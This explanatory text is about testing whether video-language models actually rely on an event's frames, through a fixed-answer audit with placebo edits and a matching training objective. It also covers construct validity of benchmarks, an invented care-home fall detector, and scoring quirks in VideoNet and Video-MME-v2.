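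Evidence dependence is the degree to which a model needs the event's frames to be confident in its answer. A simple test is to hide those frames and ask the question again. If the model then gives a different interval, it may have lost the evidence it needed or just made a different guess. Jin and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by keeping the answer fixed.

### The fixed-answer audit

For the doorknob question, the audit has four steps:

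1. Give the model the original video, the query and the annotated answer, and record how probable the model finds that answer. The model doesn't choose an answer of its own.
2. Black out the frames from 13.2 to 23.7 seconds and record the probability of the same answer.
3. Restore those frames and black out as many frames elsewhere in the video, chosen at random. This is the placebo. Repeat it with three random choices and average the results.
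4. Compare how much the probability falls in each case.

Let *x* be the original video, *x*ᴇ the video with the event's frames edited, and *x*ₒ the video with other frames edited. Let ℓ be the log-likelihood of the annotated answer, which is the natural logarithm of its probability, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Then

*d*ᴇ = ℓ(*x*) − ℓ(*x*ᴇ)

*d*ₒ = ℓ(*x*) − ℓ(*x*ₒ)

ψ = *d*ᴇ − *d*ₒ

The evidence drop *d*ᴇ is what the model loses when the event is hidden, the placebo drop *d*ₒ is what it loses when other frames are hidden, and ψ is the difference. The unit is the nat, and a drop of 0.25 nats makes each token about 22% less probable on average. To measure the effect of training, Jin and colleagues calculate

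Γ = average of (ψ after training − ψ before training)

over the questions that the model answers correctly both before and after training.

The next table gives invented numbers for the doorknob question. The first three columns of numbers are log-likelihoods.

| Model | Original | Event hidden | Other frames hidden | *d*ᴇ | *d*ₒ | ψ | Change in ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.50 | −0.75 | −0.55 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | |
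| More confident | −0.30 | −0.55 | −0.35 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Reacts to any edit | −0.30 | −1.30 | −1.20 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Depends on the event | −0.30 | −1.80 | −0.35 | 1.50 | 0.05 | 1.45 | +1.25 |

The placebo is needed to identify models like the one that reacts to any edit. That model loses almost as much when other frames are black and the event is fully visible as it does when the event is hidden. Its evidence drop quadrupled during training, so a tester who measured only *d*ᴇ would wrongly conclude that it had come to depend on the event.

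The original video cancels out of the difference, leaving ψ = ℓ(*x*ₒ) − ℓ(*x*ᴇ). As the more confident model shows, ψ therefore doesn't change if training makes the right answer more probable by the same amount on every version of the video.

Training results also depend on the random seed, which affects, for example, the order of the examples. Jin and colleagues therefore trained two pairs of models, using the same recipe but different seeds within each pair, and compared the two models in each pair. The 95% confidence intervals for Γ reached as far as 0.23 from zero, so they treat only larger values as an effect and call this limit the audit's resolution. Without it, they would have reported small changes as real, such as one model's Γ of +0.05, which had a confidence interval that excluded zero. Two runs of the same recipe can differ by more than that.

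This limit is large compared with the changes the audit has to detect. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a ψ of about 0.2, which makes an 18-token answer about 37 times less probable when the event is hidden than when other frames are hidden. If training removed this dependence entirely, Γ would be about −0.2, which is within the limit, so the audit could miss it. A second audit with 600 new questions is more reassuring. Two seeds of the same recipe differed by at most 0.08, and the models trained for accuracy from Qwen2.5-VL-7B had values of Γ between −0.07 and +0.05.

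### What training for accuracy adds

Jin and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with six models that they or others had trained from it. Accuracy rose by 9 to 20 points, but Γ never exceeded the resolution. The table shows five of them. The first was trained on 2,400 annotated examples, and the second was rewarded for intervals that overlapped the annotated ones. Other groups trained and released the last three, also with rewards for overlap.

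| Model | Change in accuracy | Γ | Change in following a moved event | Returns an interval for all-black videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on annotated times | +9.4 points | −0.09 | +7.0 points | 78% |
| Rewarded for overlap | +13.6 points | 0.00 | +8.7 points | 32% |
| Time-R1 | +12.2 points | +0.02 | +15.3 points | 80% |
| TimeZero | +19.8 points | −0.08 | +16.2 points | 97% |
| VideoChat-R1 | +20.1 points | +0.05 | +20.8 points | 100% |

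The original model returned an interval for 12% of the all-black videos, and the fine-tuned model for 78%. These answers were correct on 0.7% of all test questions for the original model and 14% for the fine-tuned model. VideoChat-R1 returned an interval for every all-black video, but this is not very informative because its answer format has no way to decline.

The three released models learned something about finding events. When the researchers swapped the event's frames with an equally long block from elsewhere in the video, these models' answers moved with the event 15 to 21 percentage points more often than the original model's did. The increases for the first two models in the table could be due to chance.

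However, much of the released models' lead came from fitting Charades-STA's original labels. The TimeLens project re-annotated the videos, and 870 test questions have the same wording in both sets. On these questions, the three released models scored 62% to 71% with the original labels, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 53%. With the new labels, the three models scored 34% to 38%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 37%.

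TimeLens-8B, a model trained on TimeLens's own data, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 20 points lower than its base model on the original labels and 9 points higher on the new ones. Much of that difference comes from how long the annotators' intervals are. When Jin and colleagues set every interval the model predicted to eight seconds, without moving its centre, accuracy on the full original test rose from 41.7% to 67.8%.

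The released models may therefore have improved at both finding events and matching the annotators' habits. The moved-event test can't fully separate the two, because it still compares each answer with an interval of the originally annotated length.

A Γ of zero also doesn't mean that the answers ignore the event. It means that they depend on the event no more than the original model's answers did. Jin and colleagues checked this by letting the models generate new answers to 1,000 questions, first with the event's frames hidden and then with as many other frames hidden. The share of accuracy that a model loses is

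evidence share = 1 − (accuracy with the event hidden) / (accuracy with other frames hidden)

| Model | Event hidden | Other frames hidden | Difference | Evidence share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.0% | 54.3% | 37.3 points | 69% |
| Fine-tuned on annotated times | 28.5% | 62.0% | 33.5 points | 54% |
| Rewarded for overlap | 25.0% | 66.8% | 41.8 points | 63% |

The fine-tuned model answers more questions correctly than the original model, but it loses fewer correct answers when the event is hidden. The model trained with overlap rewards loses more than the original does. Of the questions that only the overlap-reward model had answered correctly, it still got 88% right when other frames were hidden, but only 24% when the event was hidden. Its new answers therefore generally need the event, and it would be wrong to conclude from Γ alone that its extra accuracy came from shortcuts.

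### Training a model to depend on the event

Because the audit uses only the model's own probabilities, Jin and colleagues could also turn it into a training objective. For each training video, the objective combines four parts:

- Clean supervision rewards the model for giving the annotated answer a high probability on the original video.
- The evidence margin rewards it for giving that answer a lower probability when the event's frames are edited.
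- The placebo contrast rewards it for losing more when the event's frames are edited than when other frames are.
- The placebo bound penalises it if its placebo drop exceeds 1.25 times the original model's drop plus 0.10 nats.

The margin and the contrast measure changes relative to the original model, so training gives no credit for a difference that was already there. Jin and colleagues tested what happens when some parts are missing:

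| Objective, in addition to clean supervision | *d*ᴇ | *d*ₒ | Γ | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence margin | 2.44 | 1.65 | +0.54 | +6.7 points |
| Evidence margin and placebo contrast | 2.80 | 0.49 | +2.05 | −3.8 points |
| All parts | 1.82 | 0.01 | +1.63 | +4.4 points |

With the evidence margin alone, the model learned to lose confidence wherever the researchers edited the video. This was a new shortcut, since it satisfies the margin without relying on the event in particular. Adding the contrast fixed most of the problem, but the contrast concerns only the difference between the two drops, so both can still be large. Adding the bound then brought the placebo drop back to almost zero.

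The full objective raised Γ in all five models the researchers tried, but usually with some trade-off in accuracy. It raised accuracy on Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 4.4 points, less than half of the 9.4 points gained by fine-tuning on the same examples, and VideoChat-R1 lost 2.7 points. Giving clean supervision more weight recovers some accuracy but reduces dependence. When Jin and colleagues raised that weight from 0.25 to 1, the accuracy gain rose from 2.1 to 6.7 points and Γ fell from 2.03 to 1.03.

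The drop in accuracy almost disappeared when the objective was added, with a small weight, to training with overlap rewards. In a separate set of runs, overlap rewards alone raised accuracy by 15.9 points and left Γ at 0.04. The combination raised accuracy by 15.3 points and Γ to 0.88.

A high Γ can partly reflect a model's tendency to decline to answer. With the objective alone, most of the change in Qwen2.5-VL-7B was in the tokens that open and close the answer, which determine whether it gives a time. The timestamps contributed only 0.07 of its Γ. When the event was hidden, the model often stopped giving an interval. But it still depended on the event more than the fine-tuned model did when the researchers forced both to give an interval. In that test, relative to the original model, hiding the event lowered its score by 15 points more than hiding other frames did, compared with 5 points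 for the fine-tuned model.

A model that declines queries doesn't necessarily have a high Γ, either. Jin and colleagues audited RA-RFT, a model trained to reject queries that don't fit the video, and found that its Γ was zero.

They also checked whether the model depends on the event named in the query or just reacts to edits at the time given in the answer. For videos with two annotated events, they kept the first event's interval as the answer but asked about the second event. If a model follows the query, hiding the second event should matter more than hiding the first. It did in ten of the eleven models trained with the objective starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, TimeZero or Time-R1. In the models trained from VideoChat-R1, hiding the first event still mattered more, so their dependence was partly a reaction to the timing of the edit.

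The model trained with the objective alone was sensitive to the wording of its instructions. Two seeds of this model both had a Γ of 1.62 under the instructions used in training, but 1.24 and 0.45 under one new wording. Under another, one of the seeds declined to answer 65% of questions about intact videos. The model trained with the objective and overlap rewards was much more stable under both new wordings.

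It isn't clear that stronger dependence on the frames that contain the event makes a model more reliable on new data. Jin and colleagues compared accuracy gains on questions where events have the usual timing with gains on questions where the timing is different. The fine-tuned model kept 36% of its gain when the timing changed, and the model trained with the objective kept 35%.

### Looking inside the network

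High evidence dependence doesn't show what a model uses within the event's frames. The model might recognise a hand on a doorknob from one still frame, and blacking out the event would remove that frame along with the movement. Another way to investigate this is to examine whether the network's internal units respond to static or dynamic information.

*A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022) measured this with two kinds of video pair. In a static pair, both videos contain the same frames in shuffled order, so they share what is visible in each frame but not the movement. In a dynamic pair, the same clip appears in two artistic styles, which changes its colours and textures but keeps the movement.

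The researchers treated each channel of a layer as a unit. They ran many pairs of videos through a network and recorded each unit's average value over the clip. If a unit's values are similar for the two videos in static pairs, it responds to something that shuffling doesn't change. They called a unit static if its correlation was above 0.5 across static pairs and below 0.5 across dynamic pairs, and dynamic if the reverse was true. Joint units were above 0.5 on both, and residual units were below 0.5 on both.

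Most of the action-recognition networks tested contained mainly static and joint units just before the final classification. This held equally for transformers and three-dimensional networks. The main exception was the fast branch of SlowFast, which processes many closely spaced frames while a second branch processes fewer.

They also scored whole layers by dividing 100% among static information, dynamic information and a reference value from pairs of identical videos. The table shows the static and dynamic shares in the last layer of two networks, a slow one that receives eight widely spaced frames and a fast one that receives 32 closely spaced frames.

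| Training data | Slow, static | Slow, dynamic | Fast, static | Fast, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 38.4% | 21.4% | 30.9% | 27.3% |
| Diving48 | 34.0% | 23.1% | 27.3% | 23.8% |
| Something-Something V2 | 30.7% | 28.2% | 21.9% | 31.6% |

The differences are larger than they look from these percentages. For the slow network trained on Kinetics, the formula implies an average correlation of about 0.95 across static pairs and 0.37 across dynamic pairs. The high static correlation means that shuffling the frames hardly changed the output of the network's last layer.

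The Diving48 result is surprising because the dataset was designed to require long stretches of movement. Kowal and colleagues also found that training networks on shuffled clips reduced accuracy much more on Something-Something V2 than on Diving48. They conclude that Diving48 is a poor test of dynamic information. This is compatible with the earlier finding that objects and scenes reveal little about the type of dive, because a diver's postures in separate frames may reveal a lot even without their order.

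Posture also complicates the labels for units. Restyling a clip changes its colours but largely preserves outlines, so a unit that responds only to the shape of the body could have similar values in both kinds of pair. The unit would be labelled joint even if it didn't respond to movement.

Even a perfect label wouldn't show that a unit affects the answer. Suppose the last layer has one unit for the door's movement, *m*, and one for the kitchen, *k*, and the network calculates its score for "opening a refrigerator" as

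score = 0 × *m* + 3 × *k*

A researcher could read the movement from *m* without error, but changing *m* would never change the score. The image networks that responded to vehicles, but whose labels didn't depend on them, may be a real example. Kowal and colleagues measured correlations and didn't alter any units, so their results show what information the networks encode but not whether the networks use it. The 2026 study that trained a simple classifier to read physical plausibility from a video encoder has the same limitation.

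Information can also go unused because it's in the wrong form. In *Grounding in the Dark*, Mishra, Sternig and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to locate events in sequences of text descriptions, each turned into a list of numbers by an image-text encoder. When they gave it the encoder's numbers for video frames instead, its mean IoU on Charades-STA was 5.0 out of 100. Replacing each frame's numbers with the average for the words and phrases that best matched the frame raised the score to 14.5 without further training. The replacement added no information about the video, so the original numbers must have contained information that the model couldn't use.

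### What hiding frames can miss

Changing the input, as the audit does, gives more direct evidence of what the answer depends on than a correlation between units. But a video with ten seconds of black frames is unlike anything a model normally receives. The placebo controls for this only if the two edits are equally unusual, and they aren't quite, because the event's frames form one continuous gap while the placebo frames are scattered. A continuous gap could even help a model by marking exactly where the event was.

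Jin and colleagues repeated the audit with a continuous placebo and got similar results. They also hid the event in other ways. For the Qwen2.5-VL-7B model trained with their objective, Γ was 1.62 with black frames, 1.19 when the video froze on the last frame before the event, 0.60 when a grey box covered the centre of each frame, and 1.52 when they scrambled patches of the picture, an edit they never used in training. The model's dependence therefore isn't just a reaction to black frames, but its size varies widely with the edit.

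Neighbouring frames are a harder problem because a model could reasonably infer the event from them, for example if someone kneels at the door with a screwdriver just before the annotated interval and tests the handle just after it. The model would then have low evidence dependence without using a shortcut. When Jin and colleagues edited the frames just before or just after the event instead of the event itself, Γ stayed within 0.08 of zero, so training hadn't made the models depend on those frames. But the event was visible in that test, and the neighbouring frames might matter only when it's hidden. Hiding the event and the neighbouring frames together would test this better. Extending each end of the black gap by a tenth of the event's length raised Γ from 1.62 to 1.74, which suggests that the nearest frames contain a little of the evidence.

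The audit also needs the probability the model assigns to an answer the tester supplies, and closed models generally don't make this available. Testers can still calculate the evidence share, which requires only generated answers, although a changed answer may again just be a different guess. The TwinPast experiment with grey rectangles allows a similar calculation for Gemini 4 Argon, whose paired score was 79% lower when the rectangles covered the decisive parts of the picture than when they covered an equal area elsewhere. That figure isn't comparable with the 69% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because the questions and scoring differ, but it is good evidence that the model's correct answers usually depended on what the rectangles hid.

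## What does a benchmark score entitle us to say about a system?

A benchmark score describes one system's answers to one set of questions. For example, Gemini 4 Argon got 91.4% of TwinPast's pairs right. The claim that Gemini 4 Argon recognises events needs further argument, because it also covers videos and questions that weren't in the test. Construct validity concerns whether a score supports such a claim about ability. Psychologists developed the idea for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

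An argument for construct validity starts with a claim about what a system can do and under which conditions. The evidence for that claim includes the score and the results of any checks for other ways to get it. For example, the system might have inferred the event from the scene, eliminated answer options or memorised the test. If a system that only recognises scenes would also score 90%, a score of 90% doesn't help us tell whether a system detects the event or only recognises the scene. A score of 70% is better evidence of detection if systems that only recognise scenes score 50% on the same test.

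### From an idea to a number

Testers often leave vague what a benchmark score is meant to show. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish four levels of measurement: a broad background concept, an explicit definition of it, an instrument such as a benchmark, and the individual results. They argue that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the broad concept to the instrument, skipping the definition. For opening a door, a definition would settle whether moving the door by a centimetre counts, and whether miming the action does.

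In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how benchmark makers handle these steps. They searched 46,114 conference articles for new benchmarks of language models, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that met the study's criteria. They follow Raji and colleagues (2021) in treating a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. For Kinetics, the phenomenon is action recognition, the task is choosing a label for a clip, and the metric is top-1 or top-5 accuracy.

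Of the 445 articles, 78% defined the phenomenon, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measures what it should, 35% compared it with other benchmarks of similar phenomena, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The review excluded benchmarks that require video, so video benchmarks may be better or worse. The coding also involved judgement, and when reviewers coded 46 articles twice, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

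Later work applies the same ideas to more complicated evaluations. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) models how validity problems compound across the stages of an automated evaluation. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) examines an instrument in which one model scores another, and warns that a sound concept doesn't guarantee a working instrument. Scoring free-form video answers raises the same problem, because different judges can give the same answers quite different scores.

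### When agreement between tests is misleading

Two kinds of evidence help connect a score with an ability. Convergent evidence is agreement between different tests of the same ability. Discriminant evidence shows that the score doesn't simply track something else, such as skill at guessing from the wording.

Agreement between benchmarks is only useful if they don't share a shortcut. A system that recognises objects will do well on both UCF101 and Kinetics, so high scores on both are weak evidence that it detects actions. High scores on mimed actions, matched pairs and ordinary footage without the event would be much stronger evidence, because it is hard to find one shortcut that works on all three.

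Tests can also agree because larger models do better on almost everything. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found this problem in text benchmark results. Social scientists often look for a few hidden abilities that explain the pattern of scores. When researchers apply this method to language models, the main "ability" tends to be a stand-in for model size.

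A numerical example shows how that happens. Suppose that scores on two video benchmarks have a correlation of *r*₁₂ = 0.85 across many models, and that each benchmark has a correlation of 0.9 with model size (*r*₁ₛ and *r*₂ₛ). The correlation that remains after accounting for size is

(*r*₁₂ − *r*₁ₛ*r*₂ₛ) / √[(1 − *r*₁ₛ²)(1 − *r*₂ₛ²)] = (0.85 − 0.81) / 0.19 = 0.21

Among models of the same size, a high score on one benchmark does little to predict the score on the other, although the two benchmarks seem to agree closely overall.

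Larger models may really be better at detecting events, so an effect of size on scores doesn't rule out an effect of ability. If they are better, removing the effect of size also removes some of the ability. Kearns therefore proposes a statistical model in which size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores with some measurement error. This statistical model predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting better than the existing method based on size and past scores.

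Kearns also lists Raji and colleagues and Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) among the researchers who argue that benchmark makers should justify the link between their tests and the abilities they name. But some benchmark users don't need that link.

### Is good prediction enough?

According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), social scientists ask whether a test captures an abstract concept, while computer scientists tend to prefer easily observed quantities, such as the number of correct answers. In event recognition, this difference becomes a dispute about whether it matters which features a system uses.

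On one view, it doesn't matter whether a system detects the event or relies on shortcut features. If a system labels holiday videos correctly year after year, its owner has no reason to care whether it recognises swimmers or pools. The owner needs a test on a random sample of the videos that the system will process.

On the opposing view, past success is no reason to trust a system in new conditions unless the system relies on the right features. Bean and colleagues give an example from mathematics. A calculator-free exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will do with larger numbers.

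The first view is right about claims that concern the same kind of video, and the second about claims that go further. But "the same kind of video" is a stricter condition than it seems, because using a system can change what it sees. Suppose a fall detector in a care home responds mainly to staff hurrying into the room. It detects 90% of falls when staff arrive quickly and 20% when they don't. In the recordings used to test it, staff arrive quickly after 85% of falls, so it detects

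0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 20% = 79.5%

The home then installs the system, and staff begin to wait for its alarm. If they now arrive quickly without an alarm after only 30% of falls, the system detects 41% of all falls. The test accurately predicted the detection rate for a home where staff didn't rely on the detector.

Even a detector that uses the right features can fail in new conditions. One that tracks the falling body, for example, can fail when the camera is on the ceiling. Wu and colleagues similarly do not assume that strong results on individual video tasks imply a model of the world that generalises. Evidence that a detector uses the right features is a reason to expect it to work in new conditions, but testing it on a sample from those conditions is still the best check.

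### A fall detector in a care home

Suppose a company says its camera system "detects falls in a care home" and cites 95% accuracy on a benchmark. Half the clips in this invented benchmark show young actors falling onto a mat, and the other half show them walking, sitting and eating elsewhere in the room.

The claim has to be more precise before anyone can test it. A testable version might be that the system raises an alarm within 30 seconds for at least 90% of falls, where a fall is a resident dropping to the floor unintentionally, by day or night, in a room with a camera. The system would also have to raise no more than one false alarm per room per month, which would still allow 40 a month in a home with 40 rooms.

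The 95% accuracy has several rival explanations:

| What the system may respond to | Test | Result that supports the claim | Result that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mat | Actors fall and lie down carefully, with and without the mat | Alarms depend on the fall | Alarms depend on the mat |
| Anyone on the floor | People stretch, kneel or lie on the floor from the first frame | Few alarms | About as many alarms as for falls |
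| Any fast downward movement | People drop heavily into a chair | Few alarms | About as many alarms as for falls |
| Staff hurrying in | Falls that end before help arrives, and staff hurrying in when nobody has fallen | Alarms only for the falls | Alarms only for the staff |
| Familiar rooms and people | Recordings from a home that the developers never used | A similar hit rate | A much lower hit rate |

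The tester should also run the system on months of ordinary footage, because falls make up half of the benchmark's clips but almost none of a care home's footage.

Suppose the system raises an alarm for 93% of falls on the mat, 91% of falls elsewhere, 6% of people who lie down carefully and 70% of people who drop into a chair. These rates make it unlikely that the system relies on the mat or the position on the floor, but it may still rely on fast downward movement. The company could say that its system detects sudden descents, but not that it detects falls.

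Other failures only narrow the claim. If the system detects 92% of falls in lit rooms and 40% in dark ones, the claim fails for dark rooms but can still hold for lit ones, so a home might buy the system for a well-lit lounge.

Actors also don't fall the way frail people do, so the tester needs recordings of real falls too, which are scarce. If the system detects 28 of 30 real falls, its hit rate in the sample is 93%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 78% to 99%. This result is consistent with the claim that the system detects at least 90% of falls, but doesn't establish it.

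### Choosing a test

The fall detector needs several tests because each one excludes different explanations. The same is true of the designs that researchers use for video benchmarks:

| Test | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the action | That a high score requires the action | Whether a particular system uses the cues that remain |
| Set the action against the scene | That the scene usually outweighs the action | Reliance on clothes, objects or posture |
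| Shuffle or reverse the frames | That the system ignores their order | If the score stays the same, whether the questions depend on order |
| Withhold the video | That the wording explains the whole score | Reliance on static cues |
| Use matched pairs | That a fixed answer to each question explains the score | Reliance on posture, the first frame or traces of editing |
| Include videos without the event | That the system reports the event whenever the context fits | Whether it confuses the event with near misses that the test lacks |
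| Hide the event's frames | That the answer doesn't depend on those frames | Whether the system uses movement or a still picture within them |

The right combination of these tests depends on what we want to claim about the system. Most are unnecessary if it only sorts holiday videos, but if it has to recognise a swimmer in trouble, matched pairs and videos without an emergency are essential.

### Does the system lack knowledge or fail to see?

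A low score can also have more than one explanation. A person who has never heard of a Salchow may see every movement of a skater's jump clearly and still not be able to name it. Bean and colleagues recommend separately testing any knowledge that a benchmark requires but isn't meant to measure, and taking the results into account.

In *VideoNet*, Yadav, Salehi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two problems. Their benchmark has 5,000 clips of 1,000 specialised actions from 37 fields, including figure skating, suturing and yo-yo tricks. The wrong options are similar actions from the same field, such as a different kind of basketball dunk, so the scene is little help. Experts checked 620 clips and confirmed the labels of 97.6%. On four-option questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.9% and the open model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 45.0%.

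The researchers then asked simpler questions about whether a clip shows a named action, where guessing scores 50%. They gave the models the middle frame, the whole clip, the clip with a written definition of the action, or the clip with three example videos. For people, they took the majority answer of three non-experts on each of 698 sampled questions.

| | Middle frame | Clip | Clip and definition | Clip and three examples |
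|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.6% | 72.9% | 73.4% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.8% | 59.3% | 61.0% | 66.2% |
| People | not tested | 64.6% | 69.1% | 78.8% |

Definitions helped the models very little. Yadav and colleagues infer that the models already know what the actions are and mainly fail to connect this knowledge with subtle movements. But a small gain from definitions doesn't show that someone already had the knowledge they needed, because a definition may not convey what an action looks like. People gained 4.5 points from definitions and 14.2 from examples.

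Qwen3-VL-8B also gained more from examples than from definitions. The examples gave no information about the clip it had to judge, so at least some of its errors came from lacking information about what the action looks like. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors are harder to explain because examples lowered its score. An earlier Gemini model answered "no" more often when given examples, so the same tendency may explain part of the drop.

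Training on relevant clips can supply knowledge a model lacks. The researchers trained Molmo2-4B, a small open model, on about 162,000 clips of specialised actions, which raised its score on the yes-or-no questions from 55.3% to 66.6%. The trained model scored 58.9% with only the middle frame, more than the original model scored with the whole clip, so some of the improvement came from better use of still images. Seeing the whole clip added another 7.7 points, a larger gain than for any other model in this comparison.

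Yadav and colleagues also conclude that existing open models rely heavily on static cues, because these models gained so little from seeing the whole clip instead of a single frame. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 3.4 points, compared with 6.3 for GPT-5. But Qwen was only 9.3 points above chance with the whole clip, so the additional frames account for 37% of its advantage over guessing, compared with 28% for GPT-5 and 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By this measure, Qwen depends the least of the three on a single frame.

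### When the scoring rule lowers the score

A score can also be low because of how it is calculated. *Video-MME-v2* (2026) has 800 videos, each with four related questions, and each question has eight options. In groups of questions that test one skill in different ways, a model that answers *N* of the four correctly scores (*N*/4)², so two right answers earn a quarter of the credit instead of half. In other groups, the questions follow the steps of an argument, and answers after the first mistake don't count.

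Gemini 3 Pro answered 66.1% of the questions correctly but scored only 49.4 under these rules. Human experts answered 94.9% correctly and scored 90.7. The benchmark's makers interpret the model's drop as a lack of consistency across related questions. However, squaring lowers the score of any system that makes mistakes. If a model answers each question correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, its expected score in the first kind of group is

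*p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/4

For *p* = 0.661, that is 49.3 out of 100, so random errors would produce almost the same drop. But a model that fully understood 66.1% of the videos and failed on the rest would still score 66.1.

The makers also divide each model's group score by its accuracy and treat the ratio as a measure of robustness. With independent answers, the expected ratio is (1 + 3*p*)/4, which depends only on accuracy:

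| Model | Accuracy | Reported ratio | Ratio expected from independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.1% | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 | 55.6% | 66.5% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (reasoning version) | 49.6% | 63.3% | 62.2% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 24.0% | 40.4% | 43.0% |

The comparison is approximate because the reported scores combine both kinds of group. Even so, the ratio seems to add very little to what accuracy shows.

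The rule for step-by-step groups can also hide successful detection. In one group, about a character who fakes his death, a model that misses the first visual clue but answers the next three questions correctly scores zero. That may be a fair measure of whether the model can follow an argument from its first step, but not of whether it can recognise the individual events.

Some models also received only a small sample of each video's frames. GPT-5 received 50 frames for videos that average 10.4 minutes, or about one every 12 seconds. The largest Qwen3.5 model's accuracy was 48.9% with a limit of 64 frames and 55.9% with a limit of 512. Firestone's distinction between performance and competence suggests that the lower score partly reflected the frame limit, not just the model's competence.

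Sound also affects the score. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 66.1% with the soundtrack and 56.8% with frames alone. The makers report that scores fall steadily from basic questions to questions about change over time to complex reasoning, and they argue that errors at the lower levels cause errors higher up. Gemini's group scores on the three levels were 64.0, 50.0 and 40.6 with sound, but 43.2, 45.4 and 30.2 with frames alone. Without sound, then, it did slightly better on change over time than on the basic questions, possibly because some of the basic questions require matching sound to pictures.

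### What should appear beside the score?

To weigh these explanations, a reader needs to know how many frames the model received, whether it also received sound, the chance level and the score without the video. For questions about order, the score with shuffled frames is useful too. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which draws on 52 studies of how people should evaluate AI, finds broad agreement that reporting is a weak point. It covers recommended practice and doesn't measure how many developers include scores without video or with shuffled frames in their model cards, the documents that describe a model and its results, so readers have to check each card.

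Developers need to measure each new model's score without the video, even if a benchmark's makers say they removed questions that a model could answer that way. *Video-MME-v2* used Gemini 3 Pro to remove such questions, but in the test by Piercy and colleagues, Gemini 3.6 Flash, a later model, still scored about twice the chance level without the video.
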